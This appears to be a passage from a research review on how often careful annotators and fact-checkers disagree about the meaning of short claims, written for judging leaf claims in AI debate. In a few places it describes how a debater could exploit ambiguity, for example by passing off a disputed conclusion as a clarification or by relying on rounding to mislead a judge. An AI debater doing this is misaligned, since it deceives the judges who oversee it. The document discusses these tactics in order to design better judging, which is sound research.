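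In 28 of the 122 items, people disagreed about which part of the sentence was the main point. For example, one sentence says that a commentator has a very large following among pundits because of a particular stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether the stance explained it. Debaters can fix a claim like this by splitting it in two, if somebody notices the problem. The problem is easy to notice from the annotators' reasons, but from their labels alone, the dispute would seem to be about how many pundits make a following "very large".

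### Judging the reasons again later

Someone still has to decide which reasons are good. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave this job to the annotators themselves. Four annotators, each a master's student in computational linguistics or a co-author of the paper, labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label, or say they didn't know. This produced 1,933 label-reason pairs.

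At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 label-reason pairs, making 7,732 judgments in total. For each item, they saw every pair without names, including their own, which they might no longer recognise. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They did not have to say which label they would choose, so they could accept good reasons for two conflicting labels.

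Weber-Genzel and colleagues then applied two tests to the pairs. A pair passes self-validation if its author still accepts it, and peer validation if at least two of the other three judges accept it. They counted a label on an item as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

To see whether the annotators agreed more after this sorting, they used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

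$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between the answers that different people gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the distance one would expect if the answers fell on items by chance. As before, 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Because annotators could choose several labels, the distance has to give credit for partial overlap. The version used here, the MASI distance, compares two sets of labels $A$ and $B$:

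$$d(A,B) = 1 - m\,\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The fraction is the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels that either annotator used. The factor $m$ is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they share nothing. If one annotator answers "true" and another answers "true" and "neither", the distance is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. If the second answers only "neither", the distance is 1.

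| Pairs included | Label-reason pairs | Labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Pairs their authors still accepted | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Pairs at least two peers accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Much of the disagreement went away once people reviewed their reasons, but much of it remained. Part of the rise to 0.69 comes from the test itself. An answer needs support from two peers, so peer validation removes any reading that only its author finds reasonable, whether or not it is a mistake.

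Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained an error that an annotator had identified in their own work. Only 129 of the 878 labels, about 15%, were errors by the strict definition, so at most 129 items could contain one. The 188 must therefore include items where one annotator rejected their own reason for a label, but the label survived because another annotator stood by theirs.

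These figures don't measure how often ordinary claims go wrong, because the items came from the part of ChaosNLI that Nie and colleagues had selected for disagreement. A random sample of sentences would presumably contain less error and less variation.

### Three disputed items

According to the first sentence of one item, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator answered "true" and gave a reason that only repeated the price. A month later all four judges, including that annotator, rejected this, so it looks like a plain mistake. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives a lowest price but no highest one, and all four judges accepted their reasons.

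The fourth judge had answered "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. This judge later rejected that reason, but two of the others accepted it, so the label counts as an error under self-validation and as legitimate under peer validation. The fourth judge seems right to have rejected the reason, since "as low as 5 or 6 cents" leaves room for higher prices. The two peers presumably overlooked this.

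Peers can also confirm a reading that only one person noticed. In another item, "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and annotators had to say whether Tommy hurt his own head. Three people answered "true", and one of them added the label "neither" because the head might be somebody else's. When the other two saw this reason in the second round, they accepted it and still accepted their own reading. "His" is ambiguous here, but a count of the original labels would have shown a clear majority for "true".

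The third item is harder. The first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and in the second, these students will be delighted to see how sad it is.

| Label and reason | Author | Judges who accepted it later |
|---|---|---|
| True: "savor" implies delight | Annotator 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Neither: it isn't clear that they will be delighted | Annotator 1 | 3 and 4 |
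| Neither: they may be delighted or tortured | Annotator 3 | 3 and 4 |
| False: "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy | Annotator 4 | Nobody |

The last label looks like an error, and its author came to agree. Two of the four judges thought that savouring something means enjoying it, and the other two thought that the sentence left the question open. Peer validation nevertheless keeps only one of the four pairs, the first "neither", because Annotator 1 had changed sides since writing it, so both of its supporters were among the other three judges. The other "neither" and "true" also have two supporters each, but they fail the test because one of those supporters is the label's author.

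### Whether rejection by peers proves a reading wrong

The "savor" item shows that it does not, and some of the overall results point the same way. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how many approvals they received from judges other than their authors. Of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals, 47 were errors by the strict definition. For each of the other 53, at least one person who had chosen the label reread their reason alongside everyone else's and still accepted it.

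Peer rejection is still useful evidence. A label picked at random had only about a 15% chance of being an error, and labels with low approval were roughly three times as likely to be errors. Approval by three trained people who read the reasons was also a better guide than popularity among the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, who gave only labels. The 100 labels chosen by the fewest of those annotators contained only 35 errors. GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, was also given the reasons, and 46 of the 100 labels it scored lowest were errors. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write the reasons as well as validate them.

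Peers and authors disagreed most often over the label "neither". Of the 153 pairs with this label that failed at least one of the tests, 92 failed only peer validation, so their authors still stood by the label. A strict reader who wants the text to settle the matter will naturally answer "neither", and may well be in a minority without having made a mistake.

The author's second judgment could serve as the truth instead, but it is an uncertain substitute because authors saw the other reasons when they reconsidered their own. Some will have noticed a mistake, and others may have deferred to a majority or been swayed by a better-written sentence. An author can also repeat the same mistake a month later. The evidence against a reading is strongest when its author and the peers all reject it, as happened with the $5 price and "savor means to understand".

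Debates could use the same method with modest effort. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. That is far too slow for every claim in a large training run, but practical for a sample of leaves or for the last claim in an important debate.

### Items, people and occasions

When a judge rejects a reason, the reason may be bad, the item may be confusing, or the judge may be strict with everyone. One judgment can't separate these, but many judgments by the same people on many items can. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers and psychologists use to separate what a person thinks from the noise in their answers. It describes annotator $i$'s tendency to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$:

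$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The first term, $\mu_j$, stands for the true label of the item, and $\beta_j$ for how hard the item is for everybody. The term $\rho_i$ covers the annotator's lasting habits, such as carelessness or expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing influences, such as tiredness. A higher total means a higher probability of a correct label.

This version assumes a shared truth: each item has one right answer for everyone. In the alternative, each annotator has an individual truth,

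$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ understands item $j$. A label is then an error only by its author's own standard. If someone understands "savor" as "enjoy" and keeps to that, the first version may count them as wrong every time, and the second never does.

Chew and colleagues fitted both versions to the VariErr labels and compared ambiguous items, on which annotators had accepted more than one label, with the rest. Under shared truth, where they took the label with the most approvals as correct, the odds of error were nine times higher on the ambiguous items. Under individual truth, where an error is a reason that its author later rejects, the odds were about a third lower on the ambiguous items, so annotators were, if anything, more likely to stand by their answers there.

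The first result is close to circular, because an item counts as ambiguous when annotators accept a second label for it, and anyone who chose that second label then counts as having made an error. The second result supports the idea that people hold steady readings of their own.

Under individual truth, whether people withdrew an answer depended much more on the annotator than on the item. The model's standard deviation, in log-odds, was 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. Some people are evidently much more willing than others to withdraw their past answers, which is another reason not to treat withdrawal as a clean test for mistakes.

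A third analysis asked how likely a judge was to accept a given reason. With everything at its average, the probability was about 90%. Chew and colleagues then estimated how much it varied with four things:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Which judge was deciding | 1.08 |
| Which item it was | 0.97 |
| Which author met which judge | 0.48 |
| Which author wrote the reason | 0.13 |

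A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of reasons on an average item, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 97%. If judges of leaf claims vary as much, a debater's chances may depend heavily on who is judging.

The third row is the most direct sign of different interpretations, because it picks up pairs of people who accept each other's reasons more or less often than their general habits would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a shared one, but the evidence looks more mixed. They say that individual truths should ideally make the variation across authors and across author–judge pairs far larger than the variation across items, but here both were smaller. The largest number is for judges, and a lenient judge may understand the sentences the same way as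 a strict one.

The estimates also rest on only four people. The two "occasions" in the shared-truth analysis are two ways of scoring the same labels, not separate labelling sessions, so the study cannot measure the effect of tiredness. The paper describes the method as giving "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation, because a shared bad shortcut may be why two annotators agree so often.

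### Whether more evidence brings people together

If people disagree because they fill in missing details differently, then supplying the details should reduce the disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe expected context to settle many of the doubts they had catalogued. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already tried something similar. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a related one, and asked raters whether the new sentence followed from the old. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph around the original.

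Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The evidence that raters fell into separate camps also rose between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs. Longer texts tire people and make their answers more scattered, but random scatter shouldn't produce separate camps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people share a default understanding of a word on its own, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret, such as what the writer was trying to say. They call the experiment exploratory.

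A later study, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), used 225 items whose first sentence was originally a photo caption. Five annotators judged each item from the caption and later with the photograph in its place, giving a label, a reason and a confidence score each time. The photograph often answers questions that the caption leaves open, so one might expect the annotators to agree more when they see it.

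On average, the photographs did not reduce disagreement. Riedler and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five labels match and rises as they spread out. It was 0.47 for captions and 0.54 for photographs, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, while another 22 had the same level of disagreement with different labels. Photographs settled some questions and raised others because people noticed and interpreted different things in them.

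The reasons again revealed changes that the labels did not. Among the 850 pairs of before-and-after reasons on these 170 items, 157 came from people who kept their label but gave a different reason for it. Confidence was also a poor guide. On a scale from 1 to 6, the confidence of annotators judging captions averaged 5.4 when all five agreed and still averaged 4.7 when they split three to two. A judge who feels sure of a leaf claim may not have thought of the other reading.

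All 225 items were first labeled "neither", the judgment a picture is most likely to change, and most of the annotators were not native English speakers. Claims that people first judged true or false may behave differently. Still, revealing one more quotation may not help a debater settle a leaf. It is better to ask two readers for their reasons before and after they see the quotation, and check whether those reasons become more similar.

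### Signal or concealed error

Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement is "not noise but signal". They had annotators mark how medical terms in a sentence relate to each other. The annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus says that antibiotics treat typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Readers can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't quite say so. The disagreement was therefore a correct sign that this sentence was less clear than the first.

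They also argue that longer guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators then make choices they don't believe in. One project's guidelines treated locations as permanent, so annotators had to mark a person who "came here to get away from" the capital as located in the capital.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that researchers should preserve variation for its own sake, as a record of the different values people hold. They cite work on people's preferences between AI answers, in which Zhang and others attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, though, so error probably explains a smaller share of disagreements there than in judgments about what a text says. Xu and colleagues also concede that variation is still hard to tell from error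 in practice.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept that variation exists, but conclude that it often conceals errors. Their figures give a rough idea of how many. One label per item would have made 500 labels, and the first round produced 378 more. When annotators dropped those of their own reasons that they no longer accepted, at most a third of this surplus disappeared. Peer validation was harsher, but it removed at most 62% of the surplus, and some of what it removed was legitimate, as the "savor" item shows. The disagreements include both errors, such as the $5 newspaper, and real ambiguities, such as the one about Tommy's head, so it would be a mistake to keep or discard them all.

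The evidence that a disagreement is a difference of interpretation is strongest when a split persists among a hundred vetted annotators, when sorting annotators into camps helps predict how new people will answer, or when a reader accepts reasons for two conflicting labels. If people give up their own reasons after seeing better ones, that is the strongest evidence of a mistake. Aroyo and Welty sometimes claim more than such findings can support, as when they write that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative". Their annotators disagreed about what the sentence about DDT says, but it was never in doubt whether antibiotics treat typhus, and a debater who needed that fact could state it plainly.

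Aroyo and Welty also distrust some dissenters. To identify them, they set aside the least clear sentences and then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. Someone choosing judges for debates could track their disagreements in a similar way. A judge who disagrees with all the others on many clear claims is probably careless, but if it happens on only a single leaf, the judge may have found a reading that the others missed.

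## How often short factual claims divide careful checkers

Most of the disagreements described so far come from NLI items, but a leaf claim will usually look more like the statements that fact-checkers verify against a few documents, such as "The disposal of radioactive waste is aimed at ensuring public health". A handful of studies have asked people to verify such claims and then examined why they disagreed. The share of claims with disputed meanings ranges from a few percent to about a sixth, depending on the kind of claim and on how many unclear claims the researchers had already removed.

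### Claims checked against search results

In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer built an automatic measure of how well web search results support the claims in an AI model's answer. They first tested whether people could do the checking. GPT-4 extracted the claims, with instructions to put one event or state in each, use names instead of pronouns, and add a time and place where needed. This made the claims tidier than ordinary sentences. Annotators saw up to ten Google results per claim and marked it supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

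Three annotators judged the same 50 claims. All three agreed on 41, two agreed on another seven, and all three gave different answers on the remaining two. Song and colleagues examined the nine disputed claims and found four sources of disagreement.

| Source | Claim | What divided the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism | One annotator relied on a page about another writer, Guillermo Sucre |
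| Interpretation | Parents "can" choose a child's eye colour and intelligence | According to the evidence they "could" in theory, which one annotator thought was weaker |
| Interpretation | Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo | Several people have this name |
| Length | A 1968 karate title secured Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists | The claim has several connected parts and is hard to split |
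| Indirect evidence | Radioactive waste disposal aims to ensure public health | A regulator's page lists protecting the population from releases, but not "public health" |

They don't report how many disputes came from each source of disagreement. If each disputed claim had only one source, their examples put the number that arose from differences in interpretation between two and six of the nine, or 4% to 12% of the 50 claims. With so few claims, the true rate could easily lie outside that range.

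Some claims were unclear even though the annotators agreed on how to label them. The annotators unanimously marked 15 claims inconclusive, in some cases because the claim was too general to check. One was "Martha had passed away", where nobody could tell which Martha was meant. The annotators could agree because "inconclusive" was an option. A debate judge who has to name a winner may not have that option, and might guess which Martha the debater meant.

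Song and colleagues looked for more evidence on 15 inconclusive claims from their wider set of 320, and the search exposed another ambiguity. One claim, "As a battery discharges, the chemical reactions inside the battery slow down," had seemed to lack only evidence. They then found an article explaining that chemical reactions move electrons from one terminal to the other when a battery discharges. If the claim is about a battery that starts to discharge, the article counts against it, because the reactions become active. If it is about a battery that goes on discharging, the article doesn't help, because it doesn't cover how the reactions change over time.

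### Ambiguous items in fact-checking benchmarks

Researchers test automatic fact-checkers on benchmarks, which are collections of statements with supposedly correct labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined items from 14 benchmarks. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement.

An AI model first discarded statements that nobody could verify as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept," which removed about 42% of the statements. Dropping statements copied almost word for word from the document and balancing the labels left 1,749 items.

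Each item took a person about four minutes to check, so the paper's authors used AI models to choose which ones to inspect. Four models judged every item. If a model disputed the original label and its reasoning passed three further automatic checks, two of the authors inspected the item. They inspected 344 items and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

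First-round agreement was only 52.4%. In 106 cases, the two annotators disagreed about whether the reasoning was correct, although both had said that nothing was debatable. Some of these disagreements came from slips, which a second round of annotation corrected. Still, people can evidently give opposite answers without noticing that a question is debatable, and a debate judge working alone would have no colleague whose answer could reveal this.

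After the second round, Seo and colleagues counted 159 ambiguous items among the 1,749 (9.1%), 117 with a wrong original label (6.7%), and 68 on which the AI model was wrong.

| Class of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is about a photographer called Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company "apologizes", when its spokesperson said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" |
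| Knowledge | 20.1% | A checker has to know that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3, and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Only the linguistic class, with about 47 of the 1,749 items (2.7%), is directly about what the words mean. Most of the contextual and knowledge items seem to depend on what a checker may assume, and a debater could often settle these by supplying the missing fact. If Bob doubts that the Red Devils are Manchester United, Alice can quote an encyclopedia. The classes overlap, however, and Seo and colleagues classified each item by what they considered its main cause.

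The 9.1% is a minimum for these 1,749 items, because nobody inspected the items for which the models produced no credible objection. Seo and colleagues warn against generalising from their figures, since they removed unclear statements before they started. When they tried the same filter on 100 statements from each benchmark, it rejected 6 from one and 85 from another. They designed it to discard anything doubtful, so it probably discarded many good statements too.

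Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, point out that this kind of automatic search can't distinguish ambiguity from a labelling error, so people have to check what it finds. Their dataset has 2,044 sentences from AI-written summaries. Annotators mark a sentence as ambiguous when different readings lead to different labels, which is close to the test for a determinate claim. In one example, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. About 9% of the sentences received a separate label because they need outside knowledge to count as true, such as the knowledge that wearing a green jacket means winning golf's Masters Tournament.

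Ambiguous items and wrong labels can also change how fact-checkers rank. On the original benchmark items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, came second of nine models. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, it fell to fifth, behind several larger models it had beaten. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to ambiguity. Two of the strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

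On the ambiguous items, o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 against the original labels. An item entered this set only if at least one capable model had disputed its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. The low score therefore doesn't show that strong models can't handle ambiguous claims.

### Claims about feelings and reasons

Some claims require a checker to interpret what another person felt or why they acted. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied such claims at Cresta, a company whose AI tool analyses conversations between businesses and their customers. A manager might ask why customers chose a certain insurance plan, and the tool answers with a one-sentence claim about each conversation. Annotators judge whether the conversation supports it.

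Two annotators without guidelines reached only 0.28 on kappa, an agreement measure with the same scale as alpha. Shin and colleagues then wrote a procedure for checking a claim in parts. Annotators looked for explicit mentions of concrete things (such as the plan), explicit or implied evidence of descriptions (such as "specific"), and implied evidence of feelings and preferences. Finally, they checked whether the things in the claim were related as it described. Kappa rose to 0.58, so much of the original disagreement came from different ideas about what makes a claim factual.

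The annotators discussed the remaining disagreements over several sessions but still couldn't settle 84 claims, 31 about feelings and 53 about how things were related. The other 410 claims made it into the published dataset, so about 17% of the total had no agreed label.

The two groups seem to have different problems. In one conversation, the customer was "concerned" about an insurance card that hadn't arrived, and the claim was that they were frustrated. Some annotators thought the concern could have led to frustration, and others thought nothing in the conversation implied it. This disagreement is partly about how strong a word "frustration" is. In another conversation, a customer was happy with a plan's coverage and was also moving house, and the claim was that they chose the plan for its coverage. Everyone presumably understood the claim, but some thought the move was the more likely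 reason. Clearer wording wouldn't settle that dispute, although asking the customer might.

Shin and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.82, but they calculated it after removing the claims that the annotators couldn't agree on. The rise from 0.28 to 0.58 is better evidence of what their procedure achieved. Discussion can also produce agreement because one person is more confident than another. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this risk by showing annotators each other's reasons without names.

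### Claims about the news

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience verify about 300 claims from AI models' answers to questions about politics and current events. An AI model had extracted the claims and filtered out any that were compound, too vague to check or impossible to understand out of context. The specialists could consult outside sources, and they knew the original question, the full answer and the date the model gave it.

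The specialists' agreement on whether claims were true or false was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha. In the same project, experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.83 on what type of source it cited. The instructions should have made agreement easier, because the specialists were to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous or people could legitimately disagree about it. They evidently differed over what counts as a clear contradiction.

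Wilde and colleagues also collected the specialists' reasons. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, and less was about the facts, though they don't give a percentage. Their example is "Most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit." "Most" is fairly precise here, since the UN has 193 members and a majority is at least 97, but hardly anyone will have collected 97 official statements. One expert might accept a declaration by a large group of countries, and another might want a statement from each government. They would differ over how much evidence the claim needs, as the annotators did over Sir James's nod, and over what it takes for a state to say something "openly".

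An AI judge built from two OpenAI models was stricter than the specialists. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was either right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. If we add the claims that both had called false, about 85% of the AI judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. Wilde and colleagues don't separate the correct verdicts from the defensible ones, so the 60% doesn't measure how often claims were ambiguous. It does show that a panel of experts can label a claim "true" when there is a fair objection to it.

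### Two claims, one reading at a time

One disputed claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Suppose the restrictions in a UN resolution had expired but one country's own sanctions were still in force. The claim is false if "all restrictions" means every restriction anybody has imposed. But if the conversation was about the UN resolution, the speaker may have meant only the restrictions in it, and then the claim is true. People constantly limit "all" in this way, as when somebody looks in the fridge and says all the milk has gone.

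If one of the restrictions in the UN resolution were still in force, the ambiguity would not matter, because the claim would be false on both readings. A debater might protest that "all" loosely meant "nearly all", but a judge could reasonably reject that, because people usually choose "all" to rule out exceptions.

The other claim comes from the numerical class of Seo and colleagues: "The average weight of an American male is around 198 pounds." According to the document, the average is 197.9 pounds, which seems to fit any sensible reading of "around 198." The word "male" is more of a problem, because the document's age breakdown starts at 20 and the average therefore appears to cover only adults. If "male" includes boys, the document doesn't support the claim.

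Rounding can make a statement ambiguous if it lacks a word like "around". One definition of numerical ambiguity gives the example of a document with the number 1000.3 and a statement with 1000.

| Claim | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All restrictions have expired (the UN's have, one country's haven't) | Every restriction anyone has imposed | False |
| | Every restriction in the UN resolution | True |
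| The average American male weighs around 198 pounds (197.9 for adults) | Men aged 20 and over | True |
| | Men and boys | Not supported |
| The value is 1000 (measured as 1000.3) | Exactly 1000 | False |
| | 1000 to the nearest whole number | True |

The right reading of a number often depends on what the debater wants to prove with it. Suppose a pollution measurement is 1000.3 and the legal limit is 1000. "The measurement was 1000" is true to the nearest whole number, but if Alice uses it to argue that the factory kept within the limit, her argument depends on having rounded away the 0.3 that exceeded it. A judge who sees only the leaf has no reason to object.

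### Which rates can be compared

| Study | Claims and evidence | Checkers | Agreement | Disputed or ambiguous meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 50 claims from AI answers, search results | 3 annotators | Kappa 0.73 | 2 to 6 of 50 |
| Seo and colleagues | 1,749 benchmark statements, one document each | 2 of 5 authors, on 344 items | 52.4% in the first round | 159 ambiguous, about 47 of them linguistic |
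| Shin and colleagues | 494 claims about customer conversations, transcripts | Experts, with kappa for two annotators | Kappa 0.28, then 0.58 with guidelines | 84 unsettled, 31 of them about feelings |
| Wilde and colleagues | About 300 claims from AI news answers, outside sources | Specialists in fact-checking | Alpha 0.39 | Most disagreements about strictness, no count |

Kappa and alpha depend heavily on how common each answer is, so ranking these studies by their agreement figures can mislead. Wilde and colleagues arranged for 20% of their test claims to be false. If two experts each answered "false" at random 20% of the time, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of claims and disagree on the other 32%. An alpha of 0.39 means that the real experts disagreed about 61% as often as they would have by answering at random, so they agreed on roughly $1 - 0.61 \times 0.32 \approx 80\%$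 of claims.

For the 50 claims that Song and colleagues studied, all three pairs of annotators agreed on 41 claims and one pair agreed on another seven, so $(41 + 7/3)/50 \approx 87\%$ of pairs agreed. The gap between 0.73 and 0.39 is smaller than it looks, because it corresponds to roughly 87% and 80% of pairs agreeing. This comparison is rough because one group had three possible answers and the other had two.

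People can agree more often when they only have to compare a claim with a given text. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 100 claims with citations was supported, and they agreed on 94. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 scientific claims with candidate evidence. But when both thought the evidence was insufficient, they agreed on the kind of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time. Two judges may therefore agree that a leaf claim is unproven but ask the debaters to fix different things.

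The shares in the last column of the table are even harder to compare than the agreement figures. Seo and colleagues removed unclear statements before counting, whereas Shin and colleagues chose claims that call for interpretation, so the difference between 9% and 17% doesn't show that customer conversations are twice as ambiguous as other subjects. It is safer to conclude that some claims still have more than one reasonable reading after careful extraction and filtering, and that claims about motives, feelings and "most" people need particular care.

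### The missing rate for debates

None of these studies measured how often careful judges disagree about the meaning of claims made by trained debaters. The claims they examined came mostly from AI models answering questions or summarising documents, tasks in which unclear wording gave the models no advantage. Unclear wording can help a losing debater, and Barnes and colleagues saw human debaters exploit it. But an honest opponent can ask what a word means before the judge has to decide. The rate among leaf claims could therefore be higher or lower than the rates above, and it will depend on which questions the debaters choose to dispute.

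Researchers could measure it by collecting the final claims from many debates, giving each claim to several judges with the same transcript, and then separating mistakes from differences of interpretation, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. Judges may make many mistakes on technical subjects. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, including some hidden test claims with known answers. Working unaided, the specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right. If judges do as badly on difficult final claims, a simple count of split verdicts will greatly overstate how often the wording causes the disagreement.

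## Rewriting a claim so that it has one answer

Debaters can start repairing unclear claims without knowing how common they are. Most of the tools come from automatic fact-checking, and a workable order is:

1. Look for a second reading that would change the verdict.
2. Put back any context the claim lost when somebody took it out of the argument.
3. Choose one reading, or list the readings if nobody can tell which one the debater meant.
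4. Split the claim if it still makes several assertions.
5. Check that the result still supports the claim above it in the tree.

Fact-checkers often work on text whose author isn't there to explain it. A debater can say what a claim meant, which makes it easier to choose a reading. But a debater also wants to win, so somebody has to check that the rewritten claim plays the same role in the argument as the original.

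### Finding a second reading

One way to look for a second reading is to try writing two clearer versions of the claim, one true and one false. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea in AmbiEnt, a test dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs for natural language inference, about a third of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous pair, AmbiEnt lists every label that fits some reading, and each label comes with a rewritten sentence. "John and Anna are married" can become "John and Anna are both married" or "John and Anna are married to each other". Only the second contradicts the claim that they are not a couple.

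Rewriting the ambiguous pairs raised agreement among groups of nine crowdworkers from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67. GPT-4, then new, was bad at producing such rewrites. Human reviewers accepted its rewrites and labels for 32% of the items they checked, compared with about 90% for AmbiEnt's own.

Some models copied the ambiguous sentence and added a conclusion instead of rewriting it. For example, "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" could mean that his mother tells him to follow his dreams, or that he follows them against her advice. To separate the two readings, ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams. A debater could do the same with a leaf claim and present the disputed conclusion as a clarification.

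Newer models are much better at spotting ambiguity when the prompt tells them what to look for. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), each task contained three planted ambiguities, and models had to pick exactly three types from a list. GPT-5.1 picked the right types 88% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96%. Debaters have a harder job, because they don't know whether a claim contains three ambiguities or none. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers words like "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the speaker's situation. GPT-5.2 scored 94%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. But in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), many models were close to guessing, and the best at identifying ambiguity was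 a fairly small one, Qwen2.5-14B.

Models are much less likely to raise an ambiguity without being asked. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were not warned that queries were ambiguous. They tended to answer at once, and often assumed a meaning the user didn't intend. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the same gap between recognising an ambiguity and asking about it. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) found a related trade-off in two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each could work out whom a pronoun refers to and could notice when nobody can tell, but neither did both well at once. It therefore seems sensible to search for second readings in a separate step, with its own prompt, before asking for a verdict.

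A model can also miss a reading because it lacks a fact. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has information about only the later film will not detect the ambiguity. In their tests, more capable models could give more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of giving them all.

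To find the answers a model knows, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, the model writes a clearer question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. They keep the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. In a debate, one could ask for one restatement of a leaf claim that makes it true and another that makes it false, then give both to a model that hasn't seen the argument. If the model judges one true and the other false, and both are fair restatements, the claim needs rewriting. Tang and colleagues tested their method on questions and database queries, so nobody knows how well it would work on debaters' claims.

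### Asking models what is checkable

It would save effort if a model could identify at the outset which claims need no rewriting. Rhodes (2026) tested something similar in *Not Self-Decidable*, which had four models label each condition in a rule by whether a fixed procedure could settle it or it needed judgment. A few lines of code can settle whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels for 832 conditions, some with obvious answers and others from the EU AI Act, guidance for US brokers and the rules of an AI agent that handles credit.

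The models' labels agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases, with kappas of at least 0.92. On 231 conditions from regulatory texts, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Llama 3.1 classified 145 of these conditions as ones that a fixed procedure could settle. GPT-4o classified only 41 that way, and all but two of them were also among Llama's 145. On the credit agent's 73 rules, GPT-4o put more in this category than Llama did, 62 against 48.

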